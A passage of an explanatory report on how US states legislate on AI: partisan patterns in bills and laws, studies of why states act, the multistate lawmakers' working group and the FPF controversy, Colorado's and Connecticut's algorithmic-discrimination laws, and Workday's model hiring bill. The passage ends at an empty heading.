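But the pattern is older than 2025. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, which covers 1,116 AI bills and 175 laws from 2020 to 2025, reports that New York, New Jersey and California introduced the most bills. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most laws, 43 between them, and California was not in the top ten. Maryland votes reliably Democratic, so a Democratic state can pass a lot of AI laws.

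A Republican state can rank near the top in number of AI laws and still require little of AI companies. Hayden found rules specific to AI developers or deployers in 12 states, only a few of which were Republican.

Which party controls the state government makes even less difference to whether a state passes any AI law. Babwah Brennen found that by 1 July 2026, 61% of Republican trifectas (states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers) and 69% of Democratic ones had enacted at least one AI law that year. The gap would have closed if one or two more Republican trifectas had enacted one.

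The parties differ much more in how many bills their members introduce. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), from the Brookings Institution think tank, counted 260 AI measures introduced in 2025 by 27 June, 173 by Democrats and 84 by Republicans. Democrats held about 45% of state legislative seats in late 2021. If that share has not changed much, the average Democrat introduced about two and a half times as many AI bills as the average Republican.

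Dawson and colleagues recorded only three of the 260 as bipartisan, probably because they classified each by its lead sponsor. Babwah Brennen found that 32% of the 2025 AI laws had sponsors from both parties, but only 11% did when he counted primary sponsors alone.

### The economy before ChatGPT

These counts don't separate party from the other differences between New York and North Dakota, such as wealth, size and legislative resources. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) tried to do that for the early years in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They used the 181 AI bills in NCSL's database from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law.

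They used an event-history model, a standard tool for studying when something first happens, to estimate how a state's chance of passing its first AI law in a given year varies with its income, unemployment, party control and a dozen other characteristics. The data included each state once a year until it passed that law. In a second version, states stayed in the data after their first law, and in a third, the outcome was introducing a bill rather than passing one.

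States were less likely to introduce or pass AI bills in years when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared that voters would see AI as destroying jobs and blame anyone who seemed to be promoting it. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass a law, but both results were statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The governor's party and the legislature's average ideology made no detectable difference.

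In an earlier and much smaller set of bills, states where Trump won a larger share of the vote tended to introduce fewer AI bills, but his vote share had no clear relation to whether a state passed one. The 2025 bills show the same pattern.

The inflation result is weak. Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which is the same for all fifty states in any year, so anything else that happened nationwide in a high-inflation year would look the same in the model. Unemployment does vary by state, but it peaked almost everywhere in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. Fewer AI laws would have passed that year even if no legislator had worried about how AI looked to voters.

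Their own voting data also fit the explanation poorly. In some of their models of individual votes, legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills when unemployment and inflation were higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators value AI as a tool for economic development but put off acting until the economy improves. This is possible, but they leave it as a question for further study.

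The main model also has few laws to explain. It uses 15 explanatory variables for at most 27 laws, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. The data end three months before ChatGPT came out. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). That is more than in the whole period that Parinandi and colleagues studied. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated".

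### Do states follow their neighbours?

States often adopt policies that a neighbouring state has tried, so studies of this kind usually test for that effect. Parinandi and colleagues tested whether a state was more likely to pass an AI law if a bordering state, or one with similar ideology, had such a law by the previous year. They found no detectable effect in either case. In the interview, Parinandi said that this did not rule out AI laws spreading from state to state, and that the test is imperfect because two states may act at the same time for their own reasons.

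Later findings conflict. The UC Davis researchers report that the laws of neighbouring states do significantly predict a state's own. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), a study of AI security, used a dyadic model, which compares pairs of states to find what makes one follow the other. It found that economic capacity and the professionalism of state institutions mattered, but geographic proximity did not.

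The UC Davis result is preliminary, and states may have been responding to ChatGPT rather than copying each other. At least 40 states had passed an AI law by 2025, so nearly every state had a neighbour with one. Unless the model accounts for this nationwide rise, a shared response to ChatGPT would look like copying.

Dawson and colleagues describe bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland as closely modelled on Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. None of these states borders Colorado, so shared borders may be the wrong thing to measure.

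### Rich states file more and fail more

The Brookings researchers, now led by James Denford, then asked what active states have in common. They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), in which the researcher scores each state on conditions such as "high income" or "Democratic-leaning" and looks for combinations of conditions that states with the same outcome share. The regression models above instead estimate how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. In QCA, several combinations can lead to the same outcome, and the reasons for inaction need not be the reverse of the reasons for action.

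Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. States tended to have many bills if they combined a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, or high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. Bills tended to be few in states with a Republican-leaning electorate, in states with an old population and low income, and in states with an old population and a Republican governor.

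Texas doesn't fit this account well, since it has a Republican-leaning electorate but was among the top five states for AI bills in 2025. The article also describes its data inconsistently. It gives the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another, and it defines low activity as having no AI legislation, although every state had at least one bill.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), by the same team, examines the outcomes of 386 bills as of 20 October 2025. Richer and more highly educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. States with strong business conditions, or with less poverty, had fewer failed bills. In states where few people had advanced education or worked in technology, bills tended to remain pending. Outcomes also varied by subject. Of 114 bills on what the team calls responsible governance, 44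 had passed (39%), compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust.

These findings show only which conditions occur together. The reasons are the team's interpretation, as they often acknowledge. They "speculate" that in rich Democratic states a powerful technology industry persuades legislators to stall bills, and they "suspect" that governance bills pass easily because few people object to them. They state more firmly that educated states write more ambitious and technical bills, which attract more opposition. But none of the six conditions in the analysis (income, poverty, education and skills, business conditions, the governor's party and the electorate's leaning) measures how ambitious a bill is or how hard anyone lobbied against it.

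A bigger reason for doubt is that the underlying data still listed about three-quarters of the bills as "active" on 20 October, when most legislatures had gone home for the year. Some could carry over to 2026, but others had died without anyone voting them down. A state's failure rate in this analysis may therefore depend partly on whether its legislature formally kills bills or just lets them lapse.

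The Brookings database also seems to miss many laws. In June 2025 it listed 22 AI measures passed that year, while New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 121 AI laws by 1 July. Dawson and colleagues listed 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images and found that none had become law, yet Ballotpedia counted 42 laws on sexual deepfakes by 10 July. Different definitions explain some of these gaps, but hardly all of them, so the findings on which bills were introduced are more reliable than the findings on which passed.

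However, a separate study supports the main result. For her Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, completed in August 2025, Eunji Emily Kim collected more than 600 AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and used logistic regression to estimate each one's chance of passing. Bills from states with a larger economy or a more educated population were less likely to pass. She suggests this may be because those states have more interested parties and stricter procedures.

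Parinandi and colleagues had found that states with larger economies were *more* likely to pass AI laws. The two results are compatible because Kim estimated each bill's odds of passing, while Parinandi and colleagues estimated the odds that a state would pass any AI law in a given year. If a large state passes 4 of 60 AI bills and a small state passes 2 of 5, both states have passed AI laws, but a bill in the large state was less likely to pass.

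Kim also found that a bill is more likely to pass when its sponsor belongs to the party that controls the legislature and the governorship, and when it has more co-sponsors. After she accounted for these factors, a higher Republican share of the presidential vote went with a lower chance of passing, the opposite of what the 2025 table suggests. Republican states may pass a larger share of their bills partly because more of their sponsors belong to the governing party. Kim's collection is also much narrower than Vanderbilt's, which had over 1,000 bills for 2025 alone, so it may leave out many minor measures that pass easily.

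### Staff, pay and time

Writing rules for a new technology takes time and expertise, and legislatures differ widely in both. Political scientists measure these differences with the Squire index, which combines legislators' pay, staff numbers and session length. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts score highest. In much of the country, legislators work part-time.

Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared the index with the number of AI bills in 43 states during 2023 and 2024. Professional legislatures under Democratic control tended to have the most bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. Virginia and Texas were clear exceptions. Virginia ranked 33rd on professionalism but 5th on bills, and Texas ranked 24th on professionalism but 7th on bills.

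Langehennig searched for bills by keyword, so she may have missed some that don't use the term "artificial intelligence". For example, she lists one bill for Idaho, but the state's election-deepfake proposal alone went through three versions in 2024. She may have counted those versions as one bill.

Legislative professionalism probably affects how many AI bills a state introduces more than how many it passes. Parinandi and colleagues found no effect on either, but the later studies, including Kim's, found that institutional capacity helps. North Dakota was almost at the bottom of Langehennig's ranking, but a year later it was one of the leaders in AI laws.

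States can also add capacity for a single subject by setting up a committee on it. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have done this for AI, and 18 of these committees have published reports. The paper also cites earlier research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But legislators who already want to regulate AI are the most likely to set up a committee, so the committees may reflect existing interest rather than cause laws to pass.

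### When AI votes split the parties

Party shapes what legislators propose, and it has also come to shape how they vote. Parinandi and colleagues collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and compared the gap between the parties with the gap on all other subjects. AI bills at first divided the parties less than the average bill did, but by 2022 they divided them more. With only 32 roll calls in four years, a few contentious bills could produce this trend, and the researchers make no causal claim.

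The division came from consumer protection bills, which two readers identified as those that aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to promote equal opportunity. On these bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

A 16-point gap is large, but most Republicans still voted yes. Committee chairs and party leaders usually drop bills that are likely to lose before they reach a final vote, so the roll calls probably understate how much the parties disagree about AI bills in general.

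The case studies by Jacobson and colleagues give a better idea of what causes party fights. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican introduced a bill on the software that courts use to judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias, and some members denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The sponsor dropped this requirement but kept a rule that let the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill.

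AI hiring bills in Illinois lost some Republican support. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. In 2021 a small group of Republicans voted against a bill requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI.

In 2021, Colorado legislators voted along party lines on a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. A year later, some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, voted for a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

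Jacobson and colleagues explain such differences partly by subsystem shopping, the search for the policy field with the easiest politics. In Colorado, supporters of the facial-recognition bill combined policing with education, so the debate was not only about crime. In Idaho, the sponsor talked about technology and government in general rather than bail reform. The account is plausible, but each pair of cases differs in several ways. The two Colorado bills had different subjects, witnesses and opponents, so it is hard to tell which difference won over the Republicans. All four bills also became law, so they can't show how often shopping fails.

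Their survey of legislators, conducted before ChatGPT came out, is consistent with this. Of those surveyed, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked how to regulate it, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans chose formal regulation. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

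The response rate was under 2%, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Nobody from California, New Jersey or Texas took part. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed small differences between the parties.

More recent evidence on polarisation is mixed. Brennen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* of "deepening partisanship" in technology laws and expected the divide to grow in 2026. Midway through 2026, however, lead author Babwah Brennen found more overlap in the AI topics the two parties were working on. In 2025 he had counted companion-chatbot laws only in California and New York, both Democratic states. In the first half of 2026, six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican trifectas passed these or similar laws. Political scientist David Primo, quoted in WBHM's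 *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states*, says big tech has "scrambled the typical ideological alignments".

Agreeing on a topic has not made joint sponsorship more common. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 31% in 2026, almost the same as the year before, and the share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7%. The parties also want different things from chatbot laws. Bills with Republican support are more likely to have strong age checks and to give parents more control.

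## Lawmakers' working groups and the Connecticut and Colorado bills

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which bills in several other states followed closely, began as a Connecticut bill. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, wrote the Connecticut bill. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, borrowed heavily from it, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The two men had got to know each other while working on privacy laws, and both sat on the steering committee of a group in which legislators from different states compared ideas about AI.

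### From privacy laws to an AI working group

These legislators got much of their vocabulary, as well as their contacts, from working on privacy laws. At least 19 states have adopted comprehensive privacy laws since California did so in 2018, according to *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Most of these laws already cover automated decisions with serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan, and often require companies to disclose such decisions, assess their impact or let people opt out. Maroney wanted a national template for AI like the one that had emerged for privacy.

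In May 2023 he told Pluribus News that he planned to convene a group, and more than 60 lawmakers joined the first cohort, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Polonetsky (2025), chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), writes in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that several lawmakers asked FPF in 2023 to organise the discussions. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from more than 45 states.

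Any state legislator, state official or member of their staff could join the working group. Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. All followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a page of questions and answers, lists the steering committee that chose the topics and speakers. Maroney chaired the committee, which consisted of seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and one official of California's privacy agency.

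FPF did not publish the names of the other members, but 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter that the IAPP published in December 2024. They agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is used to make an important decision about them, and that humans should oversee such systems. The signatories planned to release draft models by the start of January and collect comments in online sessions. They said a model written by some members would not commit the others.

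In late January 2025, the group held a hearing on a new version of the Connecticut bill, a Texas bill and a general framework for legislators elsewhere, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025). Most of the invited witnesses came from industry and suggested ways to weaken the texts. The federation and a few other consumer, privacy and labour groups pointed out loopholes. One of these groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reported asking for broad definitions and a right for individuals to sue (EPIC 2025).

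The group's official purpose was to build a shared understanding, and according to its question-and-answer page, it did not aim to advance particular proposals. In practice, members also circulated bills there, and lobbyists and advocates commented on them before most state committees had seen them.

### The Connecticut bill becomes a Colorado law

Maroney ran a second working group within Connecticut, and after months of consultation he introduced a 37-page bill, SB 2, in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an automated system. It covered companies that develop or use AI systems. Part of the text apparently came from Workday, a human-resources software company that had worked with Connecticut legislators.

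The Connecticut Senate passed a slimmed-down version in April on a party-line vote. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, then threatened a veto after industry groups lobbied against the bill, and the House never voted on it. A day after the bill failed, Colorado's legislature passed Rodriguez's version, SB 205, at the end of its session.

SB 205 applied to high-risk AI systems, defined as those that materially affected decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's risks and training data. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when AI was helping to make a decision about them. Someone who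 was turned down could ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal to a human.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had first checked which harms existing law left uncovered. The Colorado Technology Association, which has more than 300 member companies, called the process rushed. It argued that the definition of AI could cover all software and that people would appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether discrimination had caused it. Consumer advocates wanted a stronger bill. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was weak and the small-business exemption far too wide.

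Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, but he wrote to legislators complaining of a "complex compliance regime" and asking them to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. In June he, Rodriguez and the attorney general jointly promised to address some of the complaints.

### The charge of importing European rules

By early 2025, legislators in many states were considering bills that shared a general design but differed in detail. According to Rogers (2025), New York's bill required an independent audit every 18 months, while the Illinois bill let individuals sue. Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but Hawaii and Illinois proposed a threshold of 25.

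In February 2025 Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, argued that these bills had their origin in the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, compared the act with bills much like Colorado's in ten states. Ball wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, and that the texts often used identical language. FPF's staff had written favourable articles about the bills, and legislators had publicly thanked the staff. Ball concluded that FPF could not have been an entirely neutral facilitator, though he conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the work.

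His best evidence is a passage in Virginia's bill, HB 2094, exempting systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for a decision. The EU's AI Act has the same four exemptions in nearly the same words.

CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025), by a Washington think tank, compared the two texts in more depth and also found the match. The rules on labelling AI-generated content were close enough that CSIS thought the drafters had copied them. But it found that the differences far outweighed the similarities:

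- The Virginia bill had about 6,000 words and the EU's Act almost 90,000.
- Virginia covered nine kinds of decision. The EU's Act covers more than 40 uses, plus 20 types of product.
- Virginia gave developers two obligations. The EU's Act gives them ten and adds nine technical requirements for each high-risk system.

Some of the shared wording came from sources other than the EU's Act. The definition of AI comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which approved it in 2019, during Trump's first term. The idea of a "consequential decision" resembles a rule in the EU's privacy regulation, and US states had already adopted versions of that rule in their privacy laws. Colorado's law had only two of Virginia's four exemptions.

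Ball was therefore right that some drafters borrowed European text. His stronger claim, that the bills imported major parts of the AI Act, fits Virginia's bill poorly because that bill left out most of the Act's requirements. The shared wording also does not show that FPF supplied the text, since legislators and their lawyers can read the Act themselves.

### Who paid FPF, and why it withdrew

The second charge was about FPF's federal funding. Joe Lonsdale wrote in Fox News (2025) that federal agencies under President Biden had committed nearly $5 million to FPF, which he called a government-funded non-profit that was "busy drafting state bills". Lonsdale is an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir and chairs a policy group called the Cicero Institute.

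Polonetsky replied on 25 February in a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its announcement of the working group. He wrote that more than 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, and that the government grants paid for work on privacy technology and international data flows, not for the group or any other work on state legislation. He said that lawmakers set the agenda and that FPF did not try to bring European-style regulation to the states, and he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in America. He also announced that FPF would stop supporting the group because misperceptions about it could damage FPF's wider mission.

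Lonsdale's figure and Polonetsky's percentage can both be true because agencies pay out large grants over several years. Ball emphasised FPF's corporate backers, which he said included nearly all the big technology companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not claim that these companies supported the bills.

Polonetsky had written in January that FPF drafted no bills and pressed no particular approach on lawmakers, but in a 2024 report on state AI bills, FPF wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Tatiana Rice, who led its work on state legislation, called Colorado's law a watershed moment. In April 2024, in *Setting the Stage*, she had described Connecticut's bill as comparable in scale to the EU's AI Act, which she meant as a sign of progress. Ten months later, critics were using the same comparison as an accusation.

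Approving of a bill is different from writing it, and none of the critics presented a draft written by FPF's staff. But outsiders cannot confirm FPF's account because of the closed sessions and the confidentiality rule.

In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, demanded FPF's records. He pointed out in his letter to Polonetsky (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) that FPF had retitled an old press release about its federal grants to remove a reference to Biden's executive order on AI. The change suggests that FPF worried about how the grants would look to the new administration, but it doesn't show that the money reached the working group.

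Consumer groups as well as free-market groups criticized the bills. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* notes that consumer groups objected to clauses that lifted the requirements when a human had reviewed the AI's output, because one person could approve everything without looking.

### Texas

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz's office also called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Polonetsky had already denied any role. He wrote that the bill's author, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank once led by Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins. Capriglione had also held local hearings and consulted Texans widely.

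FPF had an obvious interest in this version of events, but its account names a specific partner, and Cruz's letter gives no details of what FPF is supposed to have contributed. Capriglione sat on the network's steering committee, and the group discussed his bill at its January hearing.

His first version, HB 1709, was as demanding as the Democrats' bills. Companies would have had to tell consumers when they were dealing with a high-risk AI system and explain how it could affect important decisions about them. Social media firms would have had to stop advertisers from using AI that could expose users to discrimination, according to Fortune (2025). The bill would also have banned some uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), and Ball traced these bans to the EU's list of prohibited practices. If Polonetsky's account is right, a conservative foundation helped with a bill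 that drew more on European rules than Colorado's did.

In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much smaller version. This became HB 149, the act that took effect in January 2026.

### Where legislators meet now

In April 2025, Maroney told Privacy Daily that the working group was "on pause" (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*). He said FPF had provided only administrative support. The group started meeting again in July, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, told Privacy Daily that the moratorium had brought legislators of both parties closer (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*).

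Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then started the State AI Policy Forum for legislators, which first met on 26 September 2025 (Kshirsagar 2025, *The State AI Policy Forum*). Attendance is by invitation, the Chatham House Rule applies, and a steering committee of state legislators guides the choice of topics. Princeton also set out to recruit an advisory council of academics. The forum's stated aim is to build knowledge rather than to advocate or produce particular outcomes, so it did not promise to draft model bills. *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*, in Pluribus News, described the forum as a fresh start.

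Older organisations also carry ideas between states. Besides tracking bills, NCSL represents legislatures in Washington, where it lobbied against the moratorium. The Council of State Governments, which serves all three branches of state government, circulates examples of state laws among the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners goes further because its members are regulators. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin that tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing their use of AI. State insurance departments can issue the bulletin under existing law, so the policy can spread without new bills.

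### Two years of rewriting in Colorado

A Colorado task force spent months on SB 205 and reported in January 2025. According to Ball, its members agreed only on minor changes. They disagreed firmly about how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies and what the duty of care should require. Lawmakers ended the regular session in May without changing or delaying the law, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025).

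In August Polis called a special session, mainly to repair the state budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. Over five days, Democrats, technology firms, consumer advocates and unions negotiated a rewrite. They reached a tentative deal by Sunday, but it collapsed on Monday over how liable developers and deployers should be when their systems discriminate. Rodriguez said the other parties had come together but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Another author, Representative Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest at the delay. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*, Rodriguez replaced his thirteen-page rewrite with one that moved the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

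In October Polis brought together a smaller group of business, education, consumer and civil rights representatives, who met behind closed doors, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 17 March 2026 he announced that they had unanimously agreed on a plan, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) summarised as removing audits and focusing on notices. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the 2024 law, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing it.

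Rodriguez introduced his new bill, SB 189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law never took effect. The table draws mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's comparison.

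| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a human | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
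| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |
| Start | 1 February, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Companies got rid of the parts they had called most burdensome, and they no longer have to look for bias before anyone complains. People affected by a decision kept most of their rights. SB 189 sets a meaningful standard for human review by requiring that the reviewer have the power to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the machine. A rejected applicant can ask for this review but can rarely tell whether the system rejects one group more often than another.

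SB 189 also settles part of the liability question that caused the 2025 deal to collapse. In discrimination suits, courts divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault, and a developer is generally not liable when a deployer uses a system in a way the developer did not intend.

Consumer advocates may have accepted this because the alternatives looked worse. Some opponents wanted the 2024 law gone altogether, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, and xAI might have won in court. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez called his first law "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

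### Connecticut's third attempt

Maroney's bill failed again in 2025. Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* reports that the Senate passed it, Lamont threatened a second veto, and the House did not take it up. In 2026 Maroney wrote a new bill, SB 5, with Lamont and Attorney General William Tong. It passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to CT Mirror (2026).

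SB 5 covers more subjects than SB 2 but requires less of companies that use AI to make decisions. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) lists social media rules for minors first. Chatbot operators must try to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and respond with suitable resources. The law also creates training programmes and a regulatory sandbox, and requires employers to disclose when they use AI in employment decisions.

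Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that the employment rules require no risk assessments and that the law does not mention "algorithmic discrimination", the idea at the centre of Maroney's original bill. Employers still have some reason to test for bias. According to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), they cannot answer a discrimination complaint by blaming an automated tool, but they can present evidence that they tested it. MultiState thinks other states may now use the Connecticut and Colorado laws as models.

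## Model bills from companies and free-market groups

Legislators can also get ready-made text from outside government. In early 2024, while James Maroney was revising his Connecticut bill, Workday was offering legislators a model bill. Many large employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants, so a state law on AI in hiring would apply to many of its customers and possibly to Workday itself.

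### How Workday's draft reached the statehouses

Workday marked the draft confidential, but it seems to have circulated widely among legislators and their aides. A copy reached reporters at The Record, a news site owned by the security firm Recorded Future. Their article, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, contains most of what is publicly known about the campaign.

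Workday began lobbying months before the bills appeared. In October 2023 Chandler Morse, its vice president for corporate affairs, told a Maryland committee that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. In December another Workday lobbyist testified in Washington State alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce. Workday sent its model bill to Maroney, who said he considered its ideas, and on 1 March 2024 a Workday executive presented the company's approach to his multistate working group.

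By then legislators had introduced six bills whose central elements closely resembled the draft. Washington's and New York's came on 8 January, Connecticut's and Rhode Island's on 7 February, Illinois's on 8 February and California's on 15 February. Key passages of the Connecticut bill matched the draft almost word for word. In Maryland, where Morse had testified, nobody had introduced a bill.

The text reached states in different ways. Clyde Shavers, the state representative behind Washington's bill, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and had also spoken to a California legislator with a similar bill. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. If that is true, the wording reached those states some other way, perhaps because legislators copied one another.

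In California, Workday's support was public. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing her bill, AB 2930, quoted Morse, who said Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". It also quoted a Microsoft executive supporting the bill.

The history of California's bill makes it harder to tell who copied whom, though. AB 2930 was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt, after AB 331, which she introduced in January 2023 (Fletcher, 2025, *CA Legislator to Revive AI Anti Discrimination Bill in 2025*). The Record gives no date for Workday's draft, so the company may have taken some of its wording from AB 331 before passing the draft on to other states.

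### Who counts as covered

The most disputed line in the template limited the bill to automated tools developed and marketed, or modified, specifically to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as hiring. The Record found this line, with slight differences, in bills from at least six states.

This wording covers a tool only if its maker designed and sold it to control decisions, whatever the employer then does with it. A tool that only influences decisions falls outside the law, but it is unclear how much weight a tool must carry to control a decision. Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024) compares the definitions in several bills and shows that California's original AB 2930 and Virginia's HB 747 also used the phrase "controlling factor" without defining it.

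Other drafters chose broader terms. Colorado's 2024 law covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor", meaning it helped make the decision and could change the outcome. By July 2024, AB 2930 also used "substantial factor", which it defined as any part of the process that could change the result. The draft rules of California's privacy agency fell in between, covering software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision.

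Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for one job. Software scores and ranks them all. The manager opens the top 20 files, drops five and approves interviews for the other 15. Ana, ranked 18th, is one of the five. Ben is ranked 150th, and nobody opens his file.

| Wording | Ana (manager read her file) | Ben (nobody read his file) |
|---|---|---|
| "The controlling factor" (Workday-style bills) | Almost certainly not covered | Arguable, but probably not covered |
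| "Key factor" (California draft rules, July 2024) | Depends on how much the manager relied on her score | Covered |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado 2024, AB 2930 in July 2024) | Covered | Covered |

Under the Workday wording, the employer would say a manager made the decision. Ben could reasonably reply that software alone kept him from being considered. But he would also have to show that the vendor built or sold the tool to control hiring, and a vendor can easily describe its product as an aid to recruiters.

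Under the Colorado wording, the employer would have had to notify all 200 applicants that it was using the tool. Under Workday's wording, the employer would not have to tell any of them if it considered the tool exempt, so Ben might never learn that software had ranked him.

Broad wording can cover too many systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* points out that automated systems range from simple spreadsheet formulas to machine learning, which makes them hard to define in a statute. Almost anything an employer consults could change a hiring decision, even a program that only checks whether applicants hold a forklift licence and poses little risk of hidden bias. Colorado addressed some such cases by exempting systems intended for a narrow procedural task.

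The narrow clause was more common in bills that were introduced than in those that advanced. Colorado's legislature passed the broader version. Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 dropped "controlling factor" within five months and then failed, and she planned a third version for 2025. Even Colorado's much weaker 2026 law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, a lower bar than controlling it.

### The critics and Workday's reply

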